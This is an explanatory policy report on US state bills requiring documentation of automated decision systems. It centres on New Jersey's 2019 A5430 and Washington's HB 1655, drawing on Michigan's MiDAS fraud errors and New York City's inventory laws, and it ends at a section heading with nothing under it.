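# State bills requiring disclosure of automated decision systems: New Jersey's 2019 bill and what such bills make developers and users document

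## What is an automated decision system, and why did states want it disclosed?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or helps a person make one. Lenders use such systems to judge loan applications, employers to sort candidates, and public agencies to work out who gets a benefit and how much. From 2019 on, legislators in several US states proposed requiring anyone who builds or uses such a system to document what it does, what data it uses, what harm it may cause and what the builder or user has done about that harm. New Jersey's Algorithmic Accountability Act (bill A5430) would have required this of large businesses, and Washington's HB 1655 would have required it of public agencies, but neither bill passed.

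A credit score is the most familiar example. A scoring company runs a person's borrowing record (missed payments, debts, the age of the accounts) through a formula to produce a number. Some lenders refuse everyone below a cut-off, so the software in effect makes the decision. At others, the score only helps a loan officer, who weighs it with the rest of the application. Benefits calculations are similar. An assessor asks a disabled person whether she can dress, cook or get out of bed alone, and a program converts her answers into a weekly number of hours of paid help. Both kinds of system can run on rules written by a programmer, as the Michigan software described below did. They don't need machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from past data.

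The developer of a system is the person or company that builds or supplies it, and the deployer is the business or agency that uses it to make decisions about people. With a credit score, the scoring company is the developer and the lender is the deployer. The distinction matters for disclosure because the developer knows what data went into the formula and where it performs badly, while the deployer knows what happens to a person after the score is produced. Some organisations are both, such as an agency that writes its own software.

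### The documents and their readers

The bills differ a great deal in wording, but most of what they require falls into five kinds of document. One is the impact assessment, a written study of a system's purpose, design, data, risks and safeguards. New Jersey's bill called for businesses to produce these assessments, and the law firm Perkins Coie noted in *New York and New Jersey Make an Early Effort to Regulate* (2019) that the state's consumer affairs director could sue a business after reviewing them.

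An inventory is a list of the systems an organisation or government uses, with a standard set of facts about each. New York City now publishes one every year, and the latest, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers 86 tools at 19 agencies. One entry describes a model that ranks open child-abuse investigations by the predicted likelihood of severe harm, so that a review team can pick about 3,000 of some 50,000 a year for a second look. The entry lists the training data (about 815,000 records from closed investigations) and the inputs, and states that neither reviewers nor investigators see the scores, but it gives no figure for how often the predictions come true.

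Technical documentation is a developer's written account of how a system works, its data and its limits. An Idaho law of March 2019 requires a strong version of this for pretrial risk assessment tools, which score defendants awaiting trial. According to *State Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a survey by the privacy group EPIC, the law opens to the public everything the builder used to build or validate the tool. A notice is a much shorter statement telling the affected person that a system plays or played a part in a decision. Washington's bill would have required agencies to give one. A bias audit tests whether results differ between groups, for instance whether a hiring tool passes 40% of the men who apply and 25% of the women. New York City passed a law in December 2021 that requires such audits of hiring tools, though New America's *In the Absence of Federal Regulation, State and Local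 Movements are Pushing* (2022) objected that the audits need only cover race, sex and ethnicity, not disability or age.

Who can read the document matters as much as what it contains. A regulator can review trade secrets in confidence and can sue. The public, in practice journalists, researchers and advocacy groups, can compare agencies but will often get a trimmed version. A deployer needs to know where the software fails, preferably before paying for it. The Markup's *Why It's So Hard to Regulate Algorithms* describes a California bill that encouraged vendors to submit an impact report with their bids. An assessment that only a regulator can read is of little use to the affected person, who wants to know what the system did with her file and whether the facts it used were correct.

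### Michigan's fraud findings and the home care cuts

Legislators came to the subject through real cases, such as Michigan's. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud among people who had claimed jobless benefits. The agency was the deployer, and two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, played key roles in developing the system, according to the court opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS used logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules. Claimants received a fraud finding if they failed to return a questionnaire or selected certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

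The agency also miscalculated weekly earnings. It had wage figures by the quarter, but people claim benefits by the week, so it divided each quarter's wages evenly among the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging would show earnings of $500 in every week, including the eight without pay, making an honest claim look false.

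FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the original amount. According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Michelle Davison, one of the claimants who sued, did not know about the finding against her until the IRS wrote to say it had seized her tax refunds.

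Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the widely repeated figure that 93% of the state's unemployment fraud findings were wrong, and said the system had flagged 53,633 cases. The 93% covers only the 22,427 cases the state had reviewed by then, and it found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had handled these cases alone (Associated Press, 2017). Where staff had played some part, the error rate was still 47.5%, with 6,872 reversals in the first 14,454 cases reviewed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reported that when the whole review ended in August 2017,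 the state had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases and owed $20.8 million in refunds.

A reversal does not prove that the claimant was honest. Wage averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in the 47.5% batch, and in those cases the agency dropped the finding unless the employer could supply weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. The agency had to drop those findings because the US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging. An outside reader who understood unemployment insurance could see the flaw once the method was disclosed, so a page of plain description in 2013 might have exposed it two years earlier, before tens of thousands of accusations were made. This is the best argument for documentation from the Michigan case, but it depends on someone competent reading the page.

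Litigation was a slow and uneven substitute. In the federal case, the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) ended the last four plaintiffs' claims against two agency supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. In a separate class action, a state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people shared in the settlement.

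The Markup reported that in several states, software that sets how much help people get from home health aides automatically cut benefits for thousands. A person can get fewer hours than last year even though her condition hasn't changed and nobody has accused her of anything. Unless someone can explain how the program used her answers to set her hours, she has little to argue on appeal.

Lawmakers who wanted to know whether their own state used a system like MiDAS could not easily find out. Sponsors and advocates in California, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York and Washington told The Markup that they did not know clearly which systems their agencies used, and in many states agencies had refused requests for information as basic as the tools' names. This explains why so many of the bills start with disclosure and either leave prohibition for later or omit it.

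### Local Law 49: from source code to a task force

New York City tried first, with a bill that was later narrowed. James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced Int. 1696 on August 24, 2017. He had been unable to answer constituents who asked why a city system had treated them as it did. According to a summary quoted in the NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill*, his original text covered agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. Those agencies would have had to publish the source code, the instructions that programmers write, and to accept data from members of the public, run it through the system and return the result.

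Supporters of disclosure had recently struggled to get information about police software. In October, Levinson-Waldman (2017) told the committee in *Testimony of the Brennan Center for Justice* that the police department had refused her request for records on predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it. The department released some documents only after the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, sued. It still withheld the code, arguing that criminals could use it to learn where officers would patrol. Levinson-Waldman thought this unlikely because such programs pick out areas for part of a shift and do not show where each officer is.

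City officials answered that publishing the code would create security risks and let people game the systems. The Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017) quotes them as saying that "the code is such a small part of decision-making". Tech:NYC, an industry group, called the original bill "unworkable" because it could expose confidential and proprietary information. The city was partly right, since source code does not show the data from which a model learned, and few residents could read it. Vacca's other requirement, that people be able to submit a case and see the result, addressed this problem better than publishing the code, but it was also dropped.

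*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history by critics of the city's handling of the issue, describes how the disclosure requirements disappeared in under two months. A middle draft replaced the general duty to publish code with a requirement that the mayor release a list of all the city's automated decision systems with the purpose of each, and either a plan for releasing technical information or a statement of what prevented it. On December 7 an amended bill removed every disclosure requirement and kept only a task force to study the question. The Council passed it 47–0 four days later. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018.

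The task force had 18 months to recommend, among other things, how the public could get information about agency systems and how an affected person could get an explanation. Its members disagreed over what counted as an automated decision system. The definition in New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018) includes any computerized algorithm "used to make or assist in making decisions". The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) pointed out that, read literally, this covers a clerk who adds up a column in a spreadsheet and looks at the total. Some members wanted to keep the wide wording so that no important system was left out. Others thought it would make the serious systems hard to find among trivial ones and make any rule impossible to carry out. They considered alternatives for months but agreed on none.

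The task force also had little information about the systems it was studying. In April 2019 its chair told the Council that the city did not plan to list its systems, for the public or for the task force. Members from outside government repeatedly asked for real examples and eventually saw four, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. The shortage of examples and the lack of a clear definition made each other worse, because part of the case against reviewing examples was that nobody could be sure what counted as an automated decision system. The final report, in November 2019, offered criteria for deciding which systems deserve attention first, such as the size of the possible harm and how easily someone can explain the tool, but it did not change the definition.

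The city eventually got its inventory under Local Law 35, which narrowed the term. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* covers an "algorithmic tool" derived from machine learning, predictive analytics or similar methods. BetaNYC (2021), a civic technology group, quotes wording that excludes basic tools such as calculators and spreadsheets, so the clerk adding up a column of figures would not be covered. The narrower definition could also exclude a system like Michigan's, where the damage came from hand-written rules and an average that any spreadsheet can compute.

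### How a state bill dies

Vacca's bill became law, but most state bills on automated decisions did not, though few were voted down. In a typical state, a member introduces a bill, the chamber's leaders refer it to a committee, and the committee's chair decides whether it gets a hearing. If the committee approves it, often with amendments, it may go to a second committee that looks at the cost, then to the full chamber, then through the same steps in the other chamber, and finally to the governor. Legislative sessions last one year in some states and two in others. A bill that has not passed by the end of the session lapses, and a sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it under a new number and repeat the whole process. The Markup found that most of the bills on government systems had died on introduction or expired in committee after a brief hearing.

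## What would New Jersey's 2019 bill have made businesses document?

New Jersey's Algorithmic Accountability Act got further than most such bills because one committee approved it. Assemblymen Andrew Zwicker and Herb Conaway introduced it as A5430 on May 20, 2019. Their text (New Jersey Legislature, *New Jersey Algorithmic Accountability Act*) closely followed a federal bill from the month before. On June 10, the Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee approved an amended version with every change marked (New Jersey Legislature, *New Jersey Algorithmic Accountability Act*, 2019). The amendments changed only a few lines, but one removed the requirement to describe the system.

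### Which businesses and which systems

The bill defined an automated decision system as any computational process that makes a decision or helps a person make one, and that affects consumers. It gave machine learning and statistics only as examples, so a program of hand-written rules like Michigan's would have counted. A consumer was anyone in New Jersey who gave a business personal information, knowingly or not, which included job applicants and website visitors as well as customers.

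A business operating in the state would have had to comply if its average gross receipts from all locations exceeded $50 million over three tax years, if it held personal information on more than a million consumers (or a million of their computers and phones), or if it was a data broker, a company that sells or trades information about people who are neither its customers nor its employees. New Jersey has about nine million residents, so a mid-sized firm was more likely to qualify through its receipts than through its data. The committee added the "or" before the data broker condition. The introduced version had no conjunction there, so a company could have argued that the bill covered only businesses that met all three conditions.

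Unions, political organizations and sole proprietors all counted as businesses if they were big enough. The bill exempted state, local and federal agencies and their contractors and subcontractors. If New Jersey had run its own version of MiDAS, neither the agency nor the vendors would have had to file anything. Because the wording exempts the contractor itself and not just its government work, a large company with a single state contract could have claimed that its private business was exempt too. A court might have read the exemption more narrowly, but little in the text supports that reading.

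The duties applied only to high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it met any one of these tests:

- It poses a significant risk to the privacy or security of personal information, or a significant risk of inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions.
- It makes or supports decisions from extensive evaluations of people, such as predictions about their work, finances, health or movements, and those decisions change their legal rights or affect them significantly in some other way.
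- It involves information on the race, religion, health, gender, union membership, criminal record or similar traits of a significant number of consumers.
- It systematically monitors a large public place.
- It meets some further test that the state's Division of Consumer Affairs sets by rule.

The significant-risk test is badly drafted. Taken literally, it requires the software to consider how new its own technology is, when the drafters presumably meant this for whoever classifies the software. It is also circular, because a company would have to judge how risky a system is before doing the study meant to determine that risk. The test about evaluating people is much clearer. A credit score or a hiring score meets it under any interpretation, regardless of how risky its owner thinks it is. The bill gave no figure for "a significant number of consumers", so the Division would have had to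 set one.

### The impact assessment

The bill would have required businesses to produce an impact assessment for each high-risk system, covering its design, development and training data, as well as its accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. The introduced version required the assessment to include four parts: a detailed description of the system, a cost-benefit analysis, an assessment of the risks, and the measures the company would take to reduce them.

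The bill lists five things for the cost-benefit analysis to consider: how far the company limits the data it collects, how long it keeps the data and the results, what consumers can find out about the system, whether they can see their results and correct or contest them, and who else receives the results. Oddly for a cost-benefit analysis, none of these is a sum of money. The company would not have had to estimate the harm the system's mistakes caused people, or to let consumers see or contest their results. It could have fully answered the question about access by writing, "Applicants cannot see their score and cannot object to it." Still, a regulator with a hundred such answers could have seen which companies let people correct mistakes, which no New Jersey office could easily have found out in 2019.

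The bill set no test for accuracy or bias and, unlike New York City's law on hiring tools, required no numerical results. A company could have written that it had reviewed its model for unfairness and found none. The bill would have let the Division make rules requiring error rates or refusal rates by group, so much of the assessment's value would have depended on those rules, which were never written.

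A separate clause would have required the company to record "any indication of racial or other bias" it found, any threat to the security of personal information, and what it had done about either. This record would have been the most useful document in the bill for a regulator. It would also have been the most awkward for a company, because a business that tested its model carefully would have ended up with a more damaging record than one that barely tested it.

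The bill would also have required the company to consult outsiders, including independent auditors and technology experts, "if reasonably possible, as determined by the director" of the Division of Consumer Affairs. Perkins Coie's summary for clients left out this qualification. The director could have required an outside auditor for a large bank and excused a smaller firm. The bill gave the outsiders no right to see the code or the data, or to publish their own view.

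The director would also have had up to a year after enactment to impose the duties. Companies would then have had to assess existing systems as often as the director thought necessary, and new ones before putting them into use. The bill set no deadline for the first round of assessments. It also had no rule for retraining a model on newer data, which can change the model's decisions as much as replacing it would. A company could have covered several similar systems in a single assessment.

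A second document, the data protection impact assessment, covered databases and other processes that handle personal information without making decisions. The bill defined it as a study of how well such a process protects privacy and security but, unlike the EU law that uses the same name, did not list what it must contain. The definition excluded automated decision systems but included manual processes, so a room of paper files could have needed an assessment. A company with a scoring model and a customer database would have written an impact assessment for the model and a data protection impact assessment for the database.

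### What the committee changed

The introduced bill's list began with "a detailed description of the automated decision system", including its design, training, data collection and purpose. Under the committee's version, the company would instead describe the "best practices used to minimize the risk of the automated decision system" in those same areas, and would no longer have to describe the design itself.

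The change added little, since the list already ended with the measures the company would take to minimize risks. The only addition was that the company would also report practices it already follows. The change removed the one part that would have let an outsider work out what was wrong. A plain description could have exposed Michigan's wage averaging, for instance, but the agency would be unlikely to have listed the averaging among its best practices, because it did not see it as a risk.

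Under the amended bill, the assessment was still a study of the system, its design and its training data, so a company would have had to examine all of these even if it did not have to describe them. The committee also added a duty to "provide any other information the director may require". The director could have used that clause to demand the missing description from one company, or from all of them by rule, along with information that was not in the introduced version, such as complaint figures. The amended bill might have produced more information than the original if the director used this power actively, but if the director was passive or did not know what to ask for, the state would have received lists of good practices.

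### A lender's file

A hypothetical lender makes personal loans and has average receipts of $60 million a year. It built its own scoring model from 80,000 loans it made between 2012 and 2016. The model uses each applicant's income, existing debts, missed payments, time in the current job and ZIP code to predict whether she will fall behind, and gives a score out of 100. The software refuses applicants who score below 40 and approves those who score above 60, and a loan officer decides the rest.

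The lender's receipts alone bring it under the bill. The model is high-risk because it predicts people's finances and because a refused loan affects them significantly. Suppose the lender compares applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment records during the assessment, and finds that the model refuses 30% of those from four mostly Black ZIP codes and 18% of the others. It takes the ZIP code out of the model, and the refusal rates become 21% and 19%.

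| Part of the file | Introduced version, May 20 | Amended version, June 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | The 80,000 loans and their dates, the five inputs, the cut-offs at 40 and 60, the aim of predicting late payment | No such part |
| Best practices | No such part | Yearly accuracy checks, a loan officer for middling scores, limits on which staff can open files |
| Cost-benefit analysis | The lender collects no data beyond the application and credit record and keeps files for seven years; applicants learn the decision but not the score and cannot contest it; a collection agency receives some results | Same |
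| Risks | Mistakes in payment records, ZIP code acting as a stand-in for race, theft of files | Same |
| Safeguards | Encryption, a yearly retest of the model | Same |
| Record of bias | The 30% and 18% refusal rates, the removal of the ZIP code, the rates afterwards | Same |
| Other information | No such part | Whatever the director demands, for example refusal rates by age |

The ZIP code problem appears in both files because the lender looked for it and had to record it. The introduced version's file could also expose problems the lender had missed. The US economy grew steadily from 2012 to 2016, so a model built on data from those years may judge people badly in a recession. An economist at the Division could have raised this after seeing the dates in that file. The amended version's file has no dates, and the lender has no reason to mention a weakness it hasn't noticed.

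In this example, responsibility would be less clear if the lender had bought its score from a vendor, as many do. The bill did not distinguish developers from deployers. It applied to "the covered entity's" systems, and it is unclear whether a licensed score belongs to the lender or to the vendor. If it counted as the lender's, the lender would have had to study training data it had never seen, and no clause required the vendor to share that data. The vendor might have been a covered entity itself because of the number of people in its files, but then its assessment would have gone to the state, not to its customers.

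### Who would have read it, and the penalties

The business would have had to send its assessments and its record of any bias to the director once they were complete, and it could also have published them. The director did not have to publish anything, not even a list of the companies that had filed, and the bill provided no money or staff for reading the filings. It had no confidentiality clause, so it was unclear whether a journalist could have obtained a filing under the state's public records law. A5430 would not have required the lender to notify applicants it refused.

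If the director concluded from the filings that a violation threatened residents' interests, the state Attorney General could sue in federal district court. Perkins Coie wrote that the director could sue, but the bill's text gives that power to the Attorney General. The choice of a federal court is strange for a state law and is probably left over from the federal bill.

A business would have violated A5430 by failing to assess, consult, record or submit as required, but not by using a biased system. A lender that found the gap between ZIP codes, recorded it, submitted the record and changed nothing would have complied in full. It would also have given the state written evidence for a case under New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination, and the prospect of such a case may have been a stronger reason to fix the model than anything in A5430.

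The bill also made violating it an unlawful practice under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. *Section 56:8-13* (New Jersey Legislature, 2023) sets penalties of up to $10,000 for a first offense and up to $20,000 for each later one, on top of any money a court orders the business to return. For the invented lender, $10,000 is one six-thousandth of a year's receipts, and a proper outside audit could easily cost more. The penalties would have mattered only if each unassessed system, or each applicant, counted as a separate offense, and A5430 had no rule on this. Anyone who knowingly gave a violator substantial help would also have been liable, possibly including a consultant who wrote a sham assessment.

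### Could a refused applicant have sued?

A5430's link to the Consumer Fraud Act brought in that Act's remedies, which include private lawsuits. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Section 56:8-19* (2023), anyone who loses money or property because of an unlawful practice may sue, and the court must award three times the damages plus attorneys' fees. Perkins Coie told its clients that the bill "does not provide a private right of action", meaning a right for individuals to sue. That is true of A5430's own clauses, which mention only the Attorney General. But New Jersey's legislators could bar private suits plainly when they wanted to, as in their 2024 privacy law, which "expressly forecloses private rights of action", according to the law firm Troutman Pepper. A5430 had no such clause. It also voided any agreement in which a consumer waived its requirements, a protection that makes more sense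 if consumers could enforce those requirements.

So the firm's statement was too categorical, though in practice few people could have used the remedy, because a private plaintiff must show a measurable loss that the unlawful practice caused. Only the Attorney General can go to court purely to stop a practice. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Christa Robey v. SPARC Group LLC* (2024), shoppers complained that a clothing chain advertised discounts from "original" prices it had never charged. The court left standing a finding that this violated the Act, but dismissed the case by four votes to three because the shoppers had received clothes worth what they paid. The decision came five years after A5430, but the statute has required a loss since 1971. The court also recalled an older case in which a seller had forged a buyer's signature on a loan application. The buyer had no out-of-pocket loss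 because he never made a payment and the seller eventually repaid the bank.

An applicant the invented lender turned down would be in much the same position, since she has no loan but has not paid anything. A borrower who got a loan at too high a rate would have a better claim. If a bad score meant that she paid 18% instead of 14% on $10,000 for a year, she lost $400, and the court would triple it to $1,200. She would still have to prove that the missing assessment caused the high rate, meaning that the lender would have found and corrected the flaw if it had done the assessment. She would also have to find out that the assessment was missing, even though the filings went to the Division and the lender had no duty to tell her. Thousands of overcharged borrowers could conceivably bring a class action, but a single refused applicant would almost certainly have lost.

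### The bill's end, and the privacy bills after it

After the June committee vote, the full Assembly never voted on A5430. The bill had gained a third sponsor, Assemblywoman Britnee Timberlake, but no Republican sponsors. BillTrack50's *NJ A5430* (2019) dates its death to January 8, 2020, as the two-year session ended. LegiScan's *New Jersey Legislature* (2026) counts 11,459 measures introduced in that session and 844 completed, about 7%, so the bill's failure is weak evidence that legislators disliked the idea.

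Zwicker tried again within weeks, with a broader bill. The New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Disclosure and Accountability Transparency Act* (2020), or A3283, was a general privacy bill that borrowed heavily from EU law. It gave affected people some of the information that A5430 had reserved for the regulator. Under the bill, a company collecting personal information had to tell people whether it made automated decisions and provide "meaningful information concerning the logic involved" and the likely consequences. If the company shared their information with others, people could ask for the same explanation later and get an answer within 30 days. They could also refuse a decision made by software alone, unless the company needed that decision for a contract with them.

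A3283 would also have given the state more information. It required companies to complete a data protection impact assessment before processing personal information, and this time the bill listed the contents: the planned processing and its purpose, whether it was necessary and proportionate, the risks to consumers, and the measures to address them. The assessment went to a new Office of Data Protection and Responsible Use. If it showed a high risk that the company had not reduced, the company had to consult the office before processing the information. The office then had eight weeks to send written advice if it thought the plan might break the law. Companies also had to keep a running record of what they did with personal information and show it to the office on request.

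The hypothetical lender would probably have been exempt from these requirements. A3283 exempted financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and credit reporting agencies' data where federal credit reporting law already limited its use. The bill therefore largely excluded automated loan decisions. A3283 did not pass, but bills with the same title are before the current legislature. LegiScan's *NJ S2602* (2026) shows that the Senate version went to the Commerce Committee on January 13, 2026, and BillTrack50's *NJ A1360* (2026) lists the Assembly version as in committee from the same day.

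The nearest thing to A5430 that New Jersey has in force is a different privacy bill, *Senate, No. 332* (2023), which Governor Phil Murphy approved on January 16, 2024, and which took effect a year later. It requires a company to write an assessment before it uses personal data for profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of discriminatory, financial or physical harm, among other kinds, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *New Jersey Kicks Off 2024 With New Consumer Privacy Law* (2024). The company keeps the assessment until the Division of Consumer Affairs asks for it, according to the compliance vendor Osano's *New Jersey Data Privacy Act*, whereas under A5430 it would have had to send every assessment to the state as soon as it was finished. Financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act are again exempt, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *New Jersey Adopts a Comprehensive Data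 Protection Law* (2024), so the lender would owe the state no assessment today.

The Division proposed detailed rules under this law on June 2, 2025. The rules would have specified what an assessment must contain and required yearly updates for profiling, according to Wiley's *New Jersey Proposes New Privacy Rules That Would Impact Compliance*. In New Jersey, a proposed rule expires after a year unless the agency adopts it or proposes substantial changes. The Division did neither, and Regulatory Oversight's *New Jersey's Proposed Data Privacy Regulations Have Expired* (2026) reported that the proposal lapsed on June 2, 2026. The Division would have to publish the rules again and take public comments before adopting any. The lapse casts doubt on A5430's design, which left the frequency of assessments, the use of outside auditors and much of the content to the same Division.

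### Bills on discrimination, hiring and state agencies

Another line of bills prohibited discrimination without requiring businesses to document anything. S1943 of February 2020 returned two years later as S1402, according to LegiScan's *NJ S1943* (2020). The text in AGORA's *New Jersey SB1402* (2022) prohibits lenders, insurers and health care providers from discriminating through an automated decision system. Under the bill, a system discriminates if it selects members of a protected group at a disproportionate rate. The invented lender would have violated it with a racial gap in approvals, even one that it could explain by differences in income, because the bill has no defense for a legitimate business reason. A careful lender would still have calculated its approval rates to check that it was complying, but a lender that didn't would have had no records to show an investigator. S1402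 was still in the Senate Commerce Committee when its session ended in January 2024.

The hiring bills rely on bias audits. An early version, in AGORA's *New Jersey act against discrimination in automated hiring*, would have prohibited the sale of a hiring tool unless it had undergone a bias audit in the previous year. The audit had to assess whether the tool was likely to comply with discrimination law, but the bill did not require the tool to pass. The seller also had to include a free yearly audit and give the buyer the results, so deployers would have received the documentation, which A5430 did not provide for. An employer that used the tool had to tell each candidate within 30 days after the screening, by which time the candidate may well have been rejected. The fine for a first violation was at most $500.

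WPG Talk Radio reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Be Discriminatory, According to NJ Bill* that an Assembly version had cleared the Labor Committee and was awaiting a second committee. None of the bills reached the governor. The 2022 Senate bill died in January 2024, according to BillTrack50's *NJ S1926* (2022), and its successor died in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NJ S1588* (2024).

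The current version of the bill would bring the documentation to more readers. An employer would have to post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates at least ten days before using the tool, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A2726* (2026). Unlike a letter sent afterward, this notice would give candidates time to ask questions or look up the audit. A companion bill, A1021, would set standards for making the audits independent, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A1021* (2026). Both bills date from January 13, 2026. A1021 is in committee, and A2726 has not become law.

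Senator Troy Singleton's S3876 of May 2023 covered the government systems that A5430 had exempted. According to the text in AGORA's *New Jersey SB 3876* (2023), the bill required every state agency to inventory its automated systems every two years and the state's technology office to post the inventories online. It applied to systems used in important decisions about individuals, including decisions about government benefits, and its definition was broad enough to include a rule-based program like MiDAS. An agency also had to give a new Artificial Intelligence Implementation Officer 60 days' written notice before it built, bought or used a system. The officer then had 90 days to review the plan, and the agency could go ahead if the officer made no decision in that time.

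The inventory would have shown which systems state agencies used, a question that legislators in several states could not answer. It is less certain how much it would have told them about each system. The bill left the inventory's form to another new official, the Artificial Intelligence Officer, who only had to consider requiring fuller documentation of a system's design. Trade secrets were exempt from disclosure. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

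Singleton's latest bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 4279* (2026), again covers lenders. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) had already explained how the state's Law Against Discrimination applies to automated tools that employers, landlords and others use. State rules also recognize disparate impact in housing and lending, so a practice can be unlawful if it hurts one group disproportionately, whatever the intent. The bill, introduced on May 14, 2026, would write this standard into statute for automated decisions on housing and credit. One reason given in its findings is that the federal government has cut back its own disparate impact enforcement.

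Under S4279, a lender would have to carry out an impact assessment at least every two years, covering only whether its automated decision system has a disparate impact on a protected group. The assessment would not have to cover accuracy, security or how long the lender keeps its files. The lender would keep the record and show it to the Division on Civil Rights or the Attorney General on request, without source code or trade secrets. It would also have to tell people when it used such a system and offer a human review to anyone the decision hurt. The minimum fine for a violation would be $5,000.

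The bill settles the point that A5430 left to the Consumer Fraud Act. An individual could sue over a disparate impact without showing a measurable loss of money, and the lender could defend itself by proving that it had a legitimate purpose and no less discriminatory way to achieve it. For the invented lender, the gap between ZIP codes would be the central issue in a lawsuit, and its own assessment might be the plaintiff's best evidence. It is doubtful, however, that the bill would apply to this lender, because its definition of an automated decision system covers housing, mortgages, rentals and "related financial services", and a personal loan may not be related enough. The definition of a protected class has a more obvious mistake, since it begins with "an employee" although the bill is about borrowers and tenants. A committee could correct both, but as of late August 2026 LegiScan's *NJ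 S4279* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee, where S1402 had ended.

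## What would Washington's 2019 bill have made public agencies document?

Washington's HB 1655, which Representative Zack Hudgins and four colleagues introduced in January 2019, covered the public agencies that New Jersey's bill exempted. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1655* (2019) would have barred an agency from using an automated decision system until the agency had written an algorithmic accountability report on the system and the state's chief privacy officer had approved it. A matching Senate bill, SB 5527, never left its first committee, according to LegiScan's *WA SB5527* (2019).

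The bill's definition covered any computerized procedure that uses "data-based analytics" to make or support a government decision, judgment or conclusion. The bill had no high-risk category, so an agency would have written the same kind of report for a prison risk score as for a program that picks which restaurants to inspect first. It distinguished final systems, which decide without a human, from support systems, which inform a person who decides.

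### The eight parts of the report

Suppose a state agency wants to buy a program, here called HourSet, that turns a nurse's assessment of a disabled person into weekly hours of paid help. A caseworker confirms each result. The table shows what the agency might have written, and which parts were still required after a House committee rewrote the bill in February 2019.

| Part of the report | What the agency might write about HourSet | Kept in the rewrite? |
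|---|---|---|
| Name, vendor and version; what the system can do, including foreseeable abilities beyond the planned use | HourSet 2.1; sets weekly hours; could also flag clients for fraud checks | Yes |
| Types of data it takes in, how the data is generated, collected and processed, and what data it produces | Forty answers from a home visit, which place the client in one of 15 groups; each group has a set number of hours | Yes |
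| Purpose, decisions affected, final or support system, benefits and any evidence for them | Support system; meant to make awards more consistent; no studies yet | Yes |
| How the agency will meet the bill's minimum standards | A letter to each client, an appeal to a hearing officer, a contract that allows outside testing | No |
| Policy on use and data: who uses the system and when, extra rules, storage and sharing, staff training | Caseworkers run it once a year per client; the vendor can see the records; staff take a one-day course | Partly: no extra rules or training |
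| Public engagement, past and planned | Two meetings with disability groups | No |
| Possible effects on civil rights and on marginalized communities, with a plan to reduce them | People with dementia may understate their needs, so the nurse also asks a relative | Yes |
| Costs, savings and funding, including free products from vendors | $400,000 to buy and $90,000 a year to run; the first six months are free | Yes |

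The data section would probably have been the most useful. In Michigan, an honest answer would have revealed that the system averaged wages. But the bill did not clearly require agencies to document the rules or weights that turn data into a decision. The HourSet report could have described all forty questions without revealing that the program allows nothing for help at night.

The report also did not have to include an error rate. An agency had to include any research showing the system's benefits, but if none existed, it could say so. It did not have to state whether anyone had tested the system for bias, although it had to describe possible effects on marginalized groups.

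Some of the smaller requirements were shrewd. Agencies would have had to list what a system could do beyond its planned use, so residents would have learned, for example, if software bought to count cars could also read license plates. Agencies would also have had to list free products, which matters because an agency can start using a system through a free trial, with no purchase for anyone to review.

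### What the privacy officer could approve or refuse

The officer would have posted each report online and taken public comments for at least 30 days. The officer would then have decided whether the planned use met the bill's minimum standards, and could have approved, refused or changed the report. The agency would have had to follow any conditions in the approved version, so the officer could have imposed rules by editing the report. For HourSet, the officer could have added a sentence requiring a nurse to check any cut of more than five hours a week.

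The standards covered discrimination, notice, explanation, appeal, vendor access and contract terms, but not accuracy. A program that set everyone's hours equally badly could have met all of them, and the officer would have had little basis for refusing it, whatever people said in public comments.

The bill would also have banned some uses. An agency could not use a system that discriminated on grounds such as race or sex. It also could not let software trigger a weapon, or let it decide a resident's legal rights, duties or privileges without a human. The last ban would have stopped a system like MiDAS from issuing fraud findings on its own. Read literally, it would also have stopped a computer from renewing a driver's license on its own, because it applied to favorable decisions as well as harmful ones.

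The bill was inconsistent about when an agency needed approval. One section required it before an agency could develop a system, so an agency writing its own software would have had to describe a program that didn't exist yet. Another section required approval only before deployment. The bill also set no deadline for the officer's decision, gave agencies no grace period for systems already running, and had no rule on whether a new version needed a new report.

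### Notice, appeal and vendor contracts

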